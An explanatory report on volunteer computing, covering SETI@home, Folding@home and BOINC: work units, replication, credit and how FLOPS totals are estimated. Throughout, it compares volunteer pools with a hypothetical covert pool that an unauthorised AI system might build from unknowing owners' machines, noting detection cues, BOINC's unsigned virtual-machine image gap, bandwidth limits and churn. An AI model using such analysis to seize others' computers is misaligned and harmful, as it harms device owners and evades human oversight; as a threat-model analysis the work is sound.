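# Volunteer computing from SETI@home to Folding@home's 2020 exaflop, and what it shows about covert pools of consumer machines

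## What volunteer computing is and how its power is counted

Volunteer computing is scientific computing that runs on consumer devices whose owners chose to install a project's program. This program, the client, fetches jobs from the project's servers, works on them when the machine has spare capacity, and returns the results. The best-known projects are SETI@home, which searched radio-telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations, and Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move. In spring 2020 many volunteers joined Folding@home to help with coronavirus research, and its scientists estimated the pool's combined speed at just over one exaflop, or 10^18 arithmetic operations a second.

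Criminals have long assembled botnets, networks of infected devices under one operator's control, and an AI system acting without authorisation might try to do the same. The Folding@home total is not necessarily the most computing power that such a covert pool, made up of machines whose owners do not know they are being used, could reach. Volunteers are the few people who heard of a project and cared enough to join, while an intruder needs nobody's agreement and could in principle use far more machines. However, a volunteer may leave a computer on overnight and put up with the fan noise, and an intruder who wants to stay hidden cannot count on either. Comparing the two pools first requires knowing what a figure like "one exaflop" counts.

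*BOINC* (Anderson, 2018), which describes the open-source software that most volunteer projects use, dates the earliest projects to 1996 and 1997. GIMPS, the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, searched for prime numbers of a special form, and distributed.net worked on breaking ciphers.

### One work unit, from server to client and back

Project scientists cut a large calculation into work units, each a self-contained job for one machine. According to Folding@home's *How it works*, a unit in that project covers a few nanoseconds of a protein's motion. The client first contacts an assignment server, which spreads the load by directing it to one of several work servers, as described in Folding@home's *Servers* and *Architecture*. The work server sends a unit, and the client also downloads the simulation program for that unit if it doesn't already have it.

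Volunteers' machines communicate with the servers only at the beginning and end of a unit, according to *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021), the paper on the project's coronavirus work. Computing a unit takes from tens of minutes to a few days, depending on the hardware and the protein. The client then uploads the result to the same work server, or to a backup collection server if the work server is unreachable, and a statistics server adds the owner's credit to the public tables. Folding@home tells new volunteers that each unit also has a deadline of between a few days and several weeks, after which the client discards it and fetches another.

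BOINC follows much the same cycle. Its client opens every connection itself, over ordinary web protocols, so a home firewall that permits outgoing web traffic also permits BOINC. It runs most jobs at the lowest priority, behind the owner's own programs, and prompts the scientific program to save its progress every few minutes. Machines still crash, disappear or return wrong answers, whether from faulty hardware or tampering by their owners. If a result misses its deadline, the server creates a fresh copy of the job. Many projects also use replication, in which the server sends the same job to two unrelated machines and accepts the result only if their answers agree. Basic replication uses at least half of the pool's capacity for checking, though BOINC can check machines with a good record less often.

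### Jobs that split and jobs that do not

The cycle works because no unit needs anything from another unit while it runs. Anderson calls this high-throughput computing, where the goal is to finish many jobs in total rather than any one job quickly. He considers volunteer machines less suited to work that needs extreme amounts of memory or storage, or that moves a lot of data per calculation. In 2018 BOINC also had no direct support for chains of jobs in which one waits for another's output, and no way to finish a batch as fast as possible.

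A weather model is hard to run on volunteers' computers. Scientists divide the atmosphere into blocks, and at every time step each block needs the latest values from the edges of its neighbours. If a computer took one millisecond to calculate a step and a message took 50 milliseconds to cross the internet and return, the computer would spend about 98% of its time waiting. If one owner shut a laptop, the neighbouring blocks would stall, and soon the whole forecast would too. Inside a supercomputer, the same exchange takes microseconds over a purpose-built network.

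*Folding@home* (Voelz, Pande and Bowman, 2023) describes how Vijay Pande's laboratory at Stanford divided the simulation of protein folding among many computers. At first this had looked like another job that could not be split, because each instant of a molecule's motion depends on the one before. The laboratory assumed that a small protein has only two states, unfolded and folded, separated by a single high energy barrier. An unfolded protein then has a constant chance *k* per unit of time of crossing the barrier, and the probability that one simulation has not crossed by time *t* is e^(−*kt*). The probability that none of *M* independent simulations has crossed is the product of *M* such terms, e^(−*Mkt*), so the expected wait for the first crossing falls from 1/*k* to 1/(*Mk*). If a protein folds on average once in 10 microseconds, a thousand home computers that each simulate 10 nanoseconds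 will produce about one folding event between them. Researchers can work out the folding rate from the fraction of runs in which the protein folds.

The shortcut fails when there is more than one barrier. Shirts and Pande showed in 2001, in an analysis that Voelz and colleagues reproduce, that with two barriers in a row *M* separate simulations finish less than *M* times sooner, and that the shortfall can be large when *M* is large. Moving every simulation to the new state whenever one crosses a barrier restores the full speed, but the machines then have to share information. Folding@home soon ran into this problem, because even the simplest proteins turned out to have intermediate states, some of which lasted much longer than a single simulation. Pande's group responded with Markov state models, which combine many short runs into a network of shapes and the probabilities of moving between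 them. This method took years of research and suits this problem, so the pool would not be as fast on a job that nobody has found a way to split.

### Why headline figures differ

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOPS, with a final S, means floating-point operations per second. A petaflop is 10^15 FLOPS, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops. Nobody directly measures the operations that volunteers' machines perform, so every published total is an estimate, made using one of several conventions.

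A volunteer computing project's power can be counted as peak speed or delivered speed. Peak speed is what a chip would reach if all its arithmetic circuits were constantly busy. BOINC measures it with a short benchmark on ordinary processors and, for graphics cards, uses the maker's figure, which is based on core count and clock rate. Delivered speed is lower because real programs also spend time fetching data and waiting for other parts of the calculation. The ratio of actual to peak speed, which Anderson calls efficiency, can differ twofold between two computers running the same program on their ordinary processors. On graphics cards it is typically much lower and varies more. An average over the day must also allow for availability, the fraction of time a machine is on, connected and free to compute.

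BOINC measures work in credit, an estimate of the operations that went into completed jobs. One unit equals a day's work by a processor with a benchmark score of 10^9 FLOPS, or 8.64 × 10^13 FLOP. Credit is closer to delivered work than peak speed is, but it is still an estimate. For many programs, the calculation starts with running time multiplied by peak speed, and the server then scales the result towards the most efficient version of the program.

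A computer's speed also depends on the precision of its arithmetic. It can store a number in 32 bits, which gives about seven significant digits (single precision), or in 64 bits, which gives about sixteen (double precision). Makers design consumer graphics cards for games, where single precision is enough, and the cards do double-precision arithmetic far more slowly, at one thirty-second of the single-precision rate on many NVIDIA models.

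The count also depends on what is treated as one operation. A graphics card can calculate an exponential in a single step, while an ordinary x86 processor, the type in most home computers, needs many. Folding@home's question-and-answer page *FLOPS* defines native FLOPS as the count on the hardware itself, and x86 FLOPS as an estimate of what an x86 processor would need for the same calculation. An exponential or a logarithm counts as 1 native operation or 20 x86 operations, and a square root as 1 or 15. Additions and multiplications count as one in both systems and make up most of the code, so the total x86 count is closer to twice the native count. For example, if one operation in twenty were an exponential and the rest were additions and multiplications, the x86 count would be 0.95 + (0.05 × 20) = 1.95 times the native count. A listing that a volunteer copied into the forum thread *F@H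 OS Stats* during the 2020 surge shows the same pool at 473,938 native teraflops (trillions of FLOPS) and 958,011 x86 teraflops.

On older ATI cards, the conversion lowered the count instead, because the program had to calculate each force twice and the project left the redundant half out of the x86 count. In an announcement under the same title, Folding@home's *FLOPS*, the project's staff noted that they had first tried to be very conservative in counting graphics cards and that adding the x86 count would raise their overall estimate, which meant the total could go up without any new machines joining.

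Finally, the total depends on how recently a device must have returned work to count as active, and this window varies. Zimmerman and colleagues counted the processors and graphics cards that took part during three days, and noted that the project's website used a longer period for historical reasons. In *Statistics (not the usual...)*, a forum thread from spring 2020, one volunteer understood the website's window to be 50 days. The volunteer pointed out that some machines in such a count have since dropped out, some may appear twice, and some very large contributions had arrived and left within the month. A very short window undercounts, since a slow laptop may need several days to finish one unit. Anderson's figure of about 700,000 participating devices has no stated window. Counts could differ even between one project's own pages. In the 2015 thread *FAH hardware usage statistics?*, a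 volunteer found 3,114 active ATI cards on one statistics page and 6,207 on another.

A hypothetical pool shows how much these choices can change a total. Suppose 1,000 machines returned work in the past 50 days, 600 of them in the past three. Each has a GTX 980, a 2014 graphics card that Zimmerman and colleagues rate at 5 native or 10.56 x86-equivalent teraflops. The project's program reaches 40% of the card's peak, each machine is available half the time, and the project runs every job twice.

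| What the total counts | Working (teraflops) | Total (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| x86-equivalent peak, 50-day window | 1,000 × 10.56 | 10.6 |
| Native peak, 50-day window | 1,000 × 5 | 5.0 |
| Native peak, three-day window | 600 × 5 | 3.0 |
| Speed that the program reaches, three-day window | 600 × 5 × 0.4 | 1.2 |
| The same, averaged over the hours when machines are off | 600 × 5 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.6 |
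| The same, counting each replicated job once | 600 × 5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Double-precision peak, three-day window | 600 × 5 ÷ 32 | 0.09 |

The pool's x86-equivalent peak is 35 times the rate at which it produces distinct results, though both figures describe the same machines in the same week. Comparing a volunteer project's peak with a botnet's delivered average could therefore make two pools of equal size look very different in computing power.

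### Why a Linpack score is a different measurement

Zimmerman and colleagues put Folding@home's 2020 total at five times the peak of Summit, the American machine that was then the fastest conventional supercomputer. Summit's peak was about 200 petaflops. The usual world ranking of supercomputers instead uses the score on Linpack, a benchmark that times a machine as it solves one very large system of linear equations in double precision. Each processor holds part of the same matrix and exchanges data with the others throughout the calculation, so the score depends on the network as well as the chips. Summit scored 148.6 petaflops. NVIDIA, which made Summit's graphics processors, wrote in *Virus War Goes Viral* that the machine reached 3.3 exaflops, about 22 times its Linpack score, on AI tasks in mixed precision, where much of the arithmetic uses shorter numbers.

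Folding@home's total is an estimate based on the number of devices and an assumed speed for each. It is expressed in x86-equivalent operations, and the simulations run mostly in single precision. The pool has no Linpack score to compare with Summit's. Running the benchmark over home internet connections would leave the machines waiting for one another's data nearly all the time. *From Compact Plasma Particle Sources to Advanced Accelerators with Modeling at Exascale* (2023) gives the US Department of Energy's exascale goal as 10^18 double-precision operations per second. A pool whose speed came mainly from consumer graphics cards would almost certainly have missed that goal. The shortfall matters little for molecular simulation, which can use the single-precision speed.

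Linpack has its own bias, in favour of supercomputers. A Folding@home forum moderator pointed out in *Overall F@H Stats Graph?* that it scales well across all of a machine's cores, uses relatively simple mathematics and does not wait on storage. A real program may lack any of these advantages. The Department of Energy's exascale project therefore judged its scientific software by measures specific to each field, and asked for a fiftyfold improvement over seven years. For WarpX, which simulates particle accelerators, the measure was the number of particles and grid cells it could update per second. The natural equivalent for Folding@home is simulated time, the total duration of molecular motion that the volunteers' machines have computed.

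## SETI@home, 1999 to 2020

SETI@home ran at the University of California, Berkeley, for almost 21 years. Its volunteers' computers searched recordings from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico for narrowband signals, which are concentrated in a very thin slice of the radio spectrum and have no known natural source. The 2025 paper *SETI@home* (Korpela, Anderson and colleagues), the team's retrospective on collecting and first analysing the data, gives both the number of computers taking part and the rate at which they worked. Comparing the two separates the effect of recruiting volunteers from that of better hardware.

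### Recruiting and keeping volunteers

SETI@home launched on 17 May 1999, according to *Status of the UC-Berkeley SETI Efforts* (2011). Its founders thought they might get 50,000 users if they were lucky. They had 200,000 by the end of the first week and 2 million within a year, Space.com reported in *This SETI program is chasing down its final 100 signals*. The 2 million figure is a count of downloads, according to KTVU's *UC Berkeley scientists focus on 100 radio signals in search of extraterrestrial*, and many people who download a program soon stop running it. Korpela and colleagues put the peak at about one million active participants. They attribute the surge to about a year of worldwide media coverage, after which the number of volunteers gradually declined.

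Cumulative counts do not show this decline because they can only rise. SpaceNews gave one such count, more than 4 million computers, when Arecibo was still in use. The BOINC Projects wiki page *SETI@home* lists 1.8 million total users as of March 2020, but only 91,454 active ones, about one in twenty.

Korpela told Elizabeth Howell (2026), in *China's Telescope is Double-Checking Old SETI@Home Signals*, that hundreds of thousands of people had signed up before the software was fully released, mostly because enthusiasts told their friends. He also said that anyone starting such a project now would find it very difficult to get attention. The retrospective paper, however, puts the number of home computers at several billion and suggests that promotion and incentives might bring in many millions of them. SETI@home's own record favours the more cautious view, because the pool peaked during a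 burst of free publicity and never returned to that level.

The project team tried to keep volunteers. Experienced volunteers answered newcomers' questions on message boards, and some gave one-to-one help over Skype. Volunteers also moderated boards for discussing science and computing. Leader boards ranked the people who had contributed the most computing. Volunteers could form teams, usually by country, institution or type of computer, and these teams had their own leader boards. Some members recruited friends and family to raise their team's total.

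Leader boards also changed the hardware in the pool. Korpela and colleagues report that some volunteers ran the program on more computers, and that a few bought powerful machines with several graphics cards to run it. Owners who don't know they are part of a covert pool will not buy equipment for it. Volunteers also improved the software by writing versions of the client for particular processors and graphics cards, many of which the team adopted. Eventually there were dozens of official versions, and BOINC chose the fastest ones for each machine.

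Before 2005, the project used its own client, and volunteers had to install a new copy whenever the scientists changed the analysis. The project moved to BOINC that year, and the team could then update the scientific program without volunteers having to do anything.

### One job: 107 seconds of telescope data

SETI@home recorded whatever part of the sky other astronomers had pointed the telescope at. It kept a band 2.5 megahertz wide around 1.42 gigahertz, the frequency at which hydrogen emits, because astronomers anywhere in the galaxy might choose to listen there. After 2006, the recorder took 14 data streams at once from a receiver with seven beams. Staff shipped the disks to Berkeley, where a program called the splitter divided each stream into 256 bands of about 10 kilohertz and cut each band into 107-second pieces called work units. Neighbouring work units overlapped by about 20 seconds,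 so that a signal lasting 13 seconds, the longest the project usually looked for, would fall entirely within at least one.

A unit held 2^20 samples, a little over a million. At first each sample took two bits, so a unit was 256 kilobytes. As home connections improved, the team doubled the sample size to four bits, because coarse samples lose some of the signal. The project usually sent the data as text, which added about a third to the size. A 56-kilobit modem, common when the project began, could download an early unit in about 50 seconds.

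The computing took far longer because the client had to analyse the same data many thousands of times. The Earth's rotation changes the speed of the telescope relative to a distant transmitter, so a steady signal appears to drift in frequency by up to 0.16 hertz per second. At that rate, it would leave a channel one hertz wide after about six seconds. The team could correct for the Earth's motion, but it did not know how the transmitter's planet might be moving. The client therefore corrected the data for one possible drift rate, searched it, and repeated this for up to 123,000 rates.

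At each rate, the client converted the data into frequencies with a Fourier transform, using up to 15 window lengths, from under a thousandth of a second to 13.4 seconds. Short windows suit rapid pulses, and long ones suit faint, steady tones. It then looked for five patterns:

- a spike, which is a single strong reading at one frequency
- a Gaussian, a rise and fall in power that matches the telescope's beam passing over a fixed source
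- a pulse that repeats at a regular interval
- a triplet, three evenly spaced pulses
- an autocorrelation, a waveform of any shape that repeats after a short delay.

In Popular Science's *100 mystery sounds under review for signs of extraterrestrial life*, David Anderson, who co-founded SETI@home and wrote the paper on BOINC, says that testing so many drift rates multiplied the computing needed by 10,000, and that no other radio search of this kind had been able to test so many.

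On Windows computers, the median unit took 8,229 seconds (about two hours and 17 minutes) on an ordinary processor. The most widely used version for NVIDIA graphics cards took 548 seconds, about nine minutes, and the version for AMD cards took 626. Another NVIDIA version, written with CUDA, took 2,012 seconds. Graphics cards did 86% of all the computing on Windows machines. Android devices accounted for only 0.4% of the project's total.

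The client sent back only a short list of detections. If it found more than eight spikes or 30 detections in all, it stopped early and returned what it had, since the cause was almost always interference from equipment on Earth. About 3% of units typically ended this way, but the share reached 30% at bad times.

### Fewer computers, more computing

Between 2006 and 2020, the number of computers fell 60%, from 350,000 to 140,000, while the pool's throughput grew about sixfold. The table also includes counts from *Ten Years Later Still Not Even A Squeak From ET* (Sander, 2009), a Berkeley article for the project's tenth anniversary, and from the BOINC wiki. The last column is throughput divided by the number of computers.

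| Date | People | Computers | Throughput (teraflops) | Per computer (gigaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, around 1999–2000 (Korpela and colleagues) | about 1,000,000 | not given | not given | – |
| 2006 (Korpela and colleagues) | not given | 350,000 | about 100 | 0.29 |
| May 2009 (Sander) | 140,000 | 235,000 | not given | – |
| March 2020 (BOINC Projects) | 91,454 | 144,779 | not given | – |
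| 2020 (Korpela and colleagues) | not given | 140,000 | about 600 | 4.3 |

The average computer thus contributed about 15 times as much in 2020 as in 2006. If the 140,000 computers of 2020 had worked at the 2006 rate, the pool would have supplied only 40 teraflops. If all 350,000 had stayed and reached the 2020 rate, it would have supplied 1,500. Processors became faster and gained more cores, but the largest change began around 2010, when programs started using graphics cards for general calculation. Korpela and colleagues estimate that these cards are ten to a hundred times as fast as ordinary processors, and by the median run times above, the main NVIDIA version was 15 times as fast.

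Better consumer hardware may not explain all of the gain. People with slow computers may have been more likely to leave, and some of the committed volunteers who stayed had bought graphics cards to climb the leader boards. Either would raise the average without any change in the typical home computer. The figures for 1999 and 2000 are numbers of people, while those for 2006 and 2020 are numbers of machines. Sander's figures work out at 1.7 computers per person and the wiki's at 1.6, so the number of people fell by about 90% from the peak, more than a comparison of one million with 140,000 suggests.

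In 2020 the average SETI@home computer supplied 4.3 gigaflops, less than a thousandth of the 5-teraflop native peak of the GTX 980 from the earlier example. Many of the computers had no card of that kind, and the average includes hours when machines were off or busy with their owners' work. Volunteers could also divide their computers' time between several BOINC projects. Multiplying the number of devices by the peak speed of a good graphics card would therefore overstate the computing power of a pool like this one by a factor of about a thousand.

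### The lifetime total

Korpela and colleagues estimate that SETI@home performed roughly 6 × 10^23 floating-point operations over its lifetime. Anderson told KTVU that the same computing would cost hundreds of millions of dollars on Amazon's cloud service. Folding@home would have performed that many operations in about a week at its x86-equivalent speed of spring 2020.

The lifetime total of 6 × 10^23 operations does not fit easily with the yearly figures. Spread evenly over the project's life, it averages about 0.9 petaflops, which is more than the 0.6 petaflops given for 2020, after 14 years of growth. A straight-line rise from 100 teraflops in 2006 to 600 in 2020 would produce about 1.5 × 10^23 operations, and the years before 2006 would add at most 0.2 × 10^23 if the pool then ran at 100 teraflops or less. The published total is more than three times that sum. Throughput may have gone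 well above 600 teraflops at some point between 2006 and 2020, or the team may have counted the total and the yearly rates in different ways. The same paper also gives the pool's speed as roughly 10^15 operations a second, which is closer to the average implied by the total than to the yearly figures. The lifetime total is best treated as an order of magnitude, somewhere between 10^23 and 10^24.

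Some of those operations were also needed only because of old hardware. Searching for repeating pulses took about half of the arithmetic in a typical unit. When the team designed that search, home computers had very little fast memory on the chip, and a processor could waste tens or hundreds of cycles waiting for data from elsewhere. The team therefore chose a method that used more additions but kept its data in the fast memory. Korpela and colleagues think that the advantage may not have lasted beyond one generation of processors. A different program could have done the same search with fewer operations. Replication used up more of the total until the team exempted reliable machines from most checks, which reduced its share to a few percent.

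### What the servers could feed

The project had more trouble with its central servers and network than with the volunteers' computers. The team first ran the website, scheduled jobs, split data and stored results on three desktop computers, which the volunteers quickly overwhelmed. It moved to dedicated servers and storage devices, eventually about 20. Outgoing work units then filled the research centre's internet connection, which carried 100 megabits a second in each direction, and the team had to rent a commercial line ten times as fast. Later it moved the servers to the university's hosting facility, which had ample capacity.

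A rough calculation shows why the connection filled up. With its text encoding, a later work unit is about 5.6 megabits, so a 100-megabit link can send about 18 units a second. A graphics card that finishes one every 548 seconds needs only about 10 kilobits a second, which even a modem could supply. But the whole link could keep only about 9,800 such cards busy around the clock, or about 147,000 ordinary processors each working on one unit at a time. Faster volunteer machines therefore put more load on the servers even as the number of volunteers fell. The same limit would apply to anyone supplying a large pool from one place, with or without the owners' consent, unless the jobs needed less data or more computing per unit.

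SETI@home searched a narrower range of frequencies because it had to send its data over the internet. SERENDIP VI, another Berkeley instrument that used the same telescope, analysed its data on site and covered 280 megahertz, more than a hundred times as much spectrum. SETI@home could detect steady signals about eight times weaker, because its volunteers supplied the computing to test so many drift rates. In *SETI@home*, the companion paper on the project's results, Anderson, Korpela and colleagues (2025) think a new project could cover 10 or perhaps 100 times the frequency range, because home connections are now faster and disks are larger.

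### From 12 billion detections to about 100 targets

The project stopped sending out new work in March 2020, just as volunteers were joining Folding@home in large numbers. Nine months later, the Arecibo telescope collapsed. By then, the volunteers' computers had returned about 12 billion detections, nearly all of them noise or radio interference from Earth. Anderson has said that until about 2016, the team did not really know what to do with the detections.

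The next stage was a poor fit for home computers because it needed fast access to a database of billions of rows. A real transmitter should appear at the same place in the sky on different occasions, so the software had to compare detections made years apart, which meant having them all in one place. An early version took years to run. Anderson and colleagues rebuilt it so that one machine with 56 processors could remove interference in about 15 hours. A cluster at the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics in Hanover then grouped the remaining detections into candidates. This work split easily into about 250,000 separate jobs, which would take 1.6 days on 2,000 processors. The team repeated the process many times as they improved the algorithms.

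The software produced about 20 million candidates, ranked by how unlikely each was to be chance. The scientists could inspect only about 1,000 by eye, and kept roughly 200. To test whether they would have noticed a real signal, they added 3,000 artificial ones to the data. For each type of signal, the system found at least 80% of the artificial ones above a certain strength. The search was most sensitive to the narrowest signals, but it reached that sensitivity in only about 2% of the sky it covered, because the telescope was usually moving too fast. The tests support a more limited claim than Anderson's statement to Space.com that the team would have found any signal above a certain power. The required power varies greatly with the signal's bandwidth, and the artificial signals were all continuous, so they provide little evidence about pulses. More volunteers could not have fixed the gaps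 in coverage, which depended on where other astronomers had pointed the telescope.

After Arecibo's collapse, only China's Five-hundred-meter Aperture Spherical Telescope (FAST) was sensitive enough to check the candidates. The team received 23 hours of observing time, enough for 92 targets at 15 minutes each. Press reports usually round this to 100. Accounts of the follow-up differ on dates and progress. Anderson and colleagues write that it began on 24 September 2022 and had covered 80 candidates when they wrote their paper, while Popular Science and Space.com date the start to July 2025. In January 2026, Anderson told KTVU that the telescope had observed half of the 100 sources and found nothing.

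In May 2026, Korpela told Howell that the observations were "pretty far through that list" and that he had heard nothing from his Chinese colleagues, which he took to mean they had nothing significant to report. The team was in early talks about whether to check a few more candidates. Space Daily's *For 21 years, millions of volunteers let UC Berkeley use their home* (2026), published on 30 August, still lists roughly 100 targets and reports no confirmed signal.

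## BOINC and its estimate of what home computers could supply

SETI@home's original client could run only SETI@home, so any other laboratory that wanted volunteers' computers had to write its own software. In 2002 David Anderson's team at Berkeley began work on a general system, BOINC, with funding from the US National Science Foundation, and the first project to use it launched in 2004. Each project runs its own server. A volunteer installs one client, attaches it to any number of projects, and chooses how to divide the computer's time among them. In December 2018 Anderson counted about 30 volunteer computing projects, most of them on BOINC. Folding@home, the largest, kept its own software.

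Anderson also estimated that consumer devices could supply hundreds of exaflops, thousands of times what volunteers were then providing. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how many people join and how much of each computer a project can use.

### Mixed hardware and machines that vanish

Volunteers' computers differ in processor, operating system, graphics card and driver. A job that takes five minutes on one may take a week on another. Projects therefore compile a separate version of each program for every combination of hardware and software they want to support. SETI@home had 86 versions of its two programs. When a client asks for work, it describes its machine, and the server picks the version that should run fastest there. If the machine has already run more than ten jobs with a version, the server estimates speed from those jobs. Otherwise it uses the version's average across all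 machines or, failing that, the hardware's peak speed. Projects can also prepare jobs in several sizes and send the larger ones to faster machines. Anderson recommends about an hour per job, which keeps volunteers interested and limits requests to the server.

The same speed estimates help the server avoid missed deadlines. If a laptop already has 30 hours of queued work and a new job would take it 10 hours but is due in 36, the server skips that job and looks for a shorter one. The client keeps enough jobs in reserve to stay busy while it is offline or the project's server is down. It normally divides its time between projects in one-hour slices, but it regularly simulates its own queue and runs the most urgent work first if the simulation shows that a job will be late.

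When a machine disappears, the project loses only the time until its job's deadline. Anderson suggests deadlines of a few weeks for work that isn't urgent. A scientist in a hurry can set a shorter deadline, but fewer machines will then qualify, so the whole batch may finish later. Very long jobs can lose more when a machine disappears. Climateprediction.net, a climate-modelling project, had tasks that took several months of processor time on a typical computer in 2006. BOINC lets such programs upload partial results as they run, so the project keeps those results if the owner leaves.

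BOINC is meant to run without the owner noticing, but it does not always succeed. Anderson lists cooling fans that disturb people when they speed up, films that stutter because the client treats a computer as idle when no one is using the keyboard, and slow starts when several large jobs load at once. Graphics-card jobs are harder to hide than processor jobs because they perform poorly at low priority, so BOINC runs them at normal priority. Volunteers can change a setting or put up with the nuisance, but an owner who had never agreed to run the software might start looking for the cause.

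Every client also downloads programs and runs them, which would make a project's server a tempting target. BOINC requires projects to sign each program file with a private key, and recommends keeping that key on a computer that never connects to a network. If the key is kept there, someone who broke into the server could not send out a program that clients would accept. The one gap is that some projects package their work as a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, and may send its disk image as an ordinary input file, which carries no signature. Anderson considers the danger small because a substituted image could not read the owner's other files, but an intruder who wanted only computing time would not need them.

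### Checking results that may be wrong or faked

Einstein@Home, which searches for gravitational waves and pulsars, runs on BOINC. *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013) describes the system's principle of treating everything except the project's own servers as unreliable and possibly malicious. Anderson and colleagues report that at SETI@home, some owners ran their processors above the rated speed until they overheated and made errors, some versions of the program had bugs, and some volunteers hacked the client to claim credit for jobs they had not done.

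Replication deals with all of these in the same way. The server waits until different volunteers have returned a set number of copies of a job, called the quorum. If a strict majority agree, it keeps one of the matching results as the official answer and gives credit to every volunteer whose result matched. If there is no such majority, or a copy crashes, it sends another copy to someone else. The project limits the number of failures, so the server eventually stops sending out a job that crashes every computer. Einstein@Home required three matching results in its first year and two after that.

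Two computers can return slightly different results for the same task because their processors and mathematical libraries round numbers differently. Einstein@Home accepted work from Windows, Linux, Mac, FreeBSD and Solaris machines. According to *The Einstein@Home search for periodic gravitational waves in LIGO S4 data* (2008), the server first confirmed that each file had the right format and that every value was within the permitted range, then compared all possible pairs of files, allowing for small numerical differences.

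This works when small differences stay small, but in many physical simulations they grow, so two correct runs give quite different results. For these simulations, BOINC sorts computers into classes whose members produce identical results, and sends every later copy of a job to the same class as the first. The classes may depend only on the operating system and processor maker, or on the exact processor model.

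Checking every job uses half of the pool's capacity, and adaptive replication recovers most of that half. For each combination of computer and program version, the server counts how many results in a row have passed a check. Once the count exceeds a threshold, the server copies only some of that computer's jobs, and the proportion falls towards zero as the count rises. The server counts each version separately because a computer may be reliable on its processor but faulty on its graphics card.

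If the server copies a fraction *p* of jobs, each accepted result takes about 1 + *p* runs, so full replication (*p* = 1) takes two. If a reliable computer does 1,000 jobs and the server copies all of the first 10 and 3% of the rest, that makes about 40 extra runs. This 4% overhead is in line with the few percent that SETI@home reached.

The saving depends on most volunteers being honest. A volunteer could build up a good record and then begin to fake results. At a 3% checking rate, the chance that 100 fakes in a row would pass is 0.97^100, or about 5%. But on average about 32 fakes would pass before the first one failed, and more if the rate had fallen further. At SETI@home, a failed check returned the computer to full checking until it had again produced several valid results. The result of a test for whether a number is prime is nearly always "no", so a cheat could send "no" every time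 and usually be right. Programs like this need an extra safeguard, such as also returning numbers that only the full calculation would produce.

Some volunteers fake results to gain credit. The operator of a covert pool would award no credit, so the machines' owners would have no reason to cheat, but overheated processors and buggy programs would still produce errors.

### Credit as a measure of work

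BOINC calculates credit in different ways for different programs. If every job does the same calculation, the project can time one on a reference computer and award a fixed amount. If a program repeats the same step an unpredictable number of times, the project can award credit per step. Other programs need an estimate, which begins with the peak count of a job:

peak count = running time × share of each processor used × that processor's peak speed

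Suppose the same job takes 10,000 seconds on a processor core with a peak of 4 gigaflops, and 200 seconds on a graphics card with a peak of 1,000 gigaflops. Multiplying time by peak speed gives 4 × 10^13 operations for the core and 2 × 10^14 for the card, so the card was only a fifth as efficient relative to its peak. BOINC scales the card's count down to match the more efficient version, and both volunteers claim 4 × 10^13. A second correction adjusts for individual computers that are unusually slow or fast for their peak speed. If copies of one job still have different claims, the server takes a weighted average that limits the effect of outliers.

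The resulting figure probably still exceeds the number of operations performed, because even the most efficient version runs below its processor's peak speed. Every valid copy of a replicated job also earns credit, so a total derived from credit includes the repeat runs used to check results. Credit totals also depend on the unit used, because the day's work that counts as one credit in Anderson's paper counts as 200 in BOINC's public statistics.

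Volunteers who had built up credit on one project were reluctant to join another and start from zero, so BOINC introduced a combined score across all projects.

### The computers behind SETI@home in 2006

Anderson and Fedak's *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing* gives the most detailed description of a volunteer pool. It analysed 331,785 computers that had completed SETI@home work in the two weeks before 10 February 2006. About a quarter of those with a stated location were at a workplace or school rather than a home. About 1% of users had more than ten machines each, and they supplied 14% of the total. The top two users had 2,987 and 1,783 machines.

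The average computer scored 1.6 gigaflops on BOINC's benchmark, which gives the pool a combined peak of 535 teraflops. Anderson and Fedak multiplied this by the following averages to estimate how much of it SETI@home could use.

| Factor | Average |
|---|---|
| Fraction of the time that the client was running | 0.81 |
| Fraction of that time when it was allowed to compute | 0.84 |
| Fraction of processor time that the job received | 0.90 |
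| Fraction left after running each job twice | 0.50 |
| SETI@home's share among the owner's projects | 0.92 |
| All five together | 0.28 |

The result is about 150 teraflops. Multiplying the factors assumes they are independent, which may not be true, since a computer that is always on may also be busy. The study's conclusion gives a sustained rate of 95.5 teraflops and does not explain the difference. The lower figure is close to the 100 teraflops that SETI@home's own retrospective gives for 2006, and probably better reflects the computing power the project received.

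The first three factors multiply to 0.61, so a volunteer's processor was available about 60% of the time. That figure is for people who wanted to help. By default, BOINC paused whenever someone was using the computer, and 72% of users had changed the setting so that it kept running, which an owner who doesn't know about the program won't do.

Memory and disk space were plentiful. The average computer had 819 megabytes of memory and 36 gigabytes of free disk space, and SETI@home used about 32 megabytes of the memory and 10 megabytes of the disk. The internet connection was the tighter limit, with an average download speed of 289 kilobits a second. Anderson and Fedak measured how much data a program needed in megabytes per 3.6 × 10^12 operations, which is an hour's work for a 1-gigaflop computer. SETI@home needed about 0.025 megabytes per hour of processor time, while some other astronomy programs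 needed 60 or even 660. At its average speeds, a computer in this pool could download about 80 megabytes for every 3.6 × 10^12 operations it performed, so a program that needed more data than that would leave the processor idle part of the time.

The paper concluded that tens or hundreds of teraflops remained available even for programs that needed 100 or 1,000 megabytes. It acknowledged leaving out the load on the project's servers and on internet providers. Supplying 100 teraflops of computing at 100 megabytes per unit would take about 22 gigabits a second, more than 200 times the capacity of the university link that SETI@home had filled.

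Computers also left quickly. Among those that had made no contact for at least a month, the average time between first and last contact was 91 days. This figure understates how long volunteers stayed, because it omits machines that were still active and because resetting the client made an old machine look like a new one. The size of a steady pool is the arrival rate multiplied by the average lifetime. With a 91-day average, SETI@home would have needed about 3,600 new computers a day to stay the same size. A pool of 100 million would need more than a million a day.

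### What the 2018 census counted

In December 2018 Anderson reported that about 700,000 devices were taking part in volunteer computing. They had about 4 million processor cores and 560,000 graphics cards, and they delivered an average of 93 petaflops. The ordinary processors had an average benchmark score of 16.5 gigaflops per device, so together they could have supplied at most 12 petaflops. Graphics cards must therefore have done at least seven-eighths of the work.

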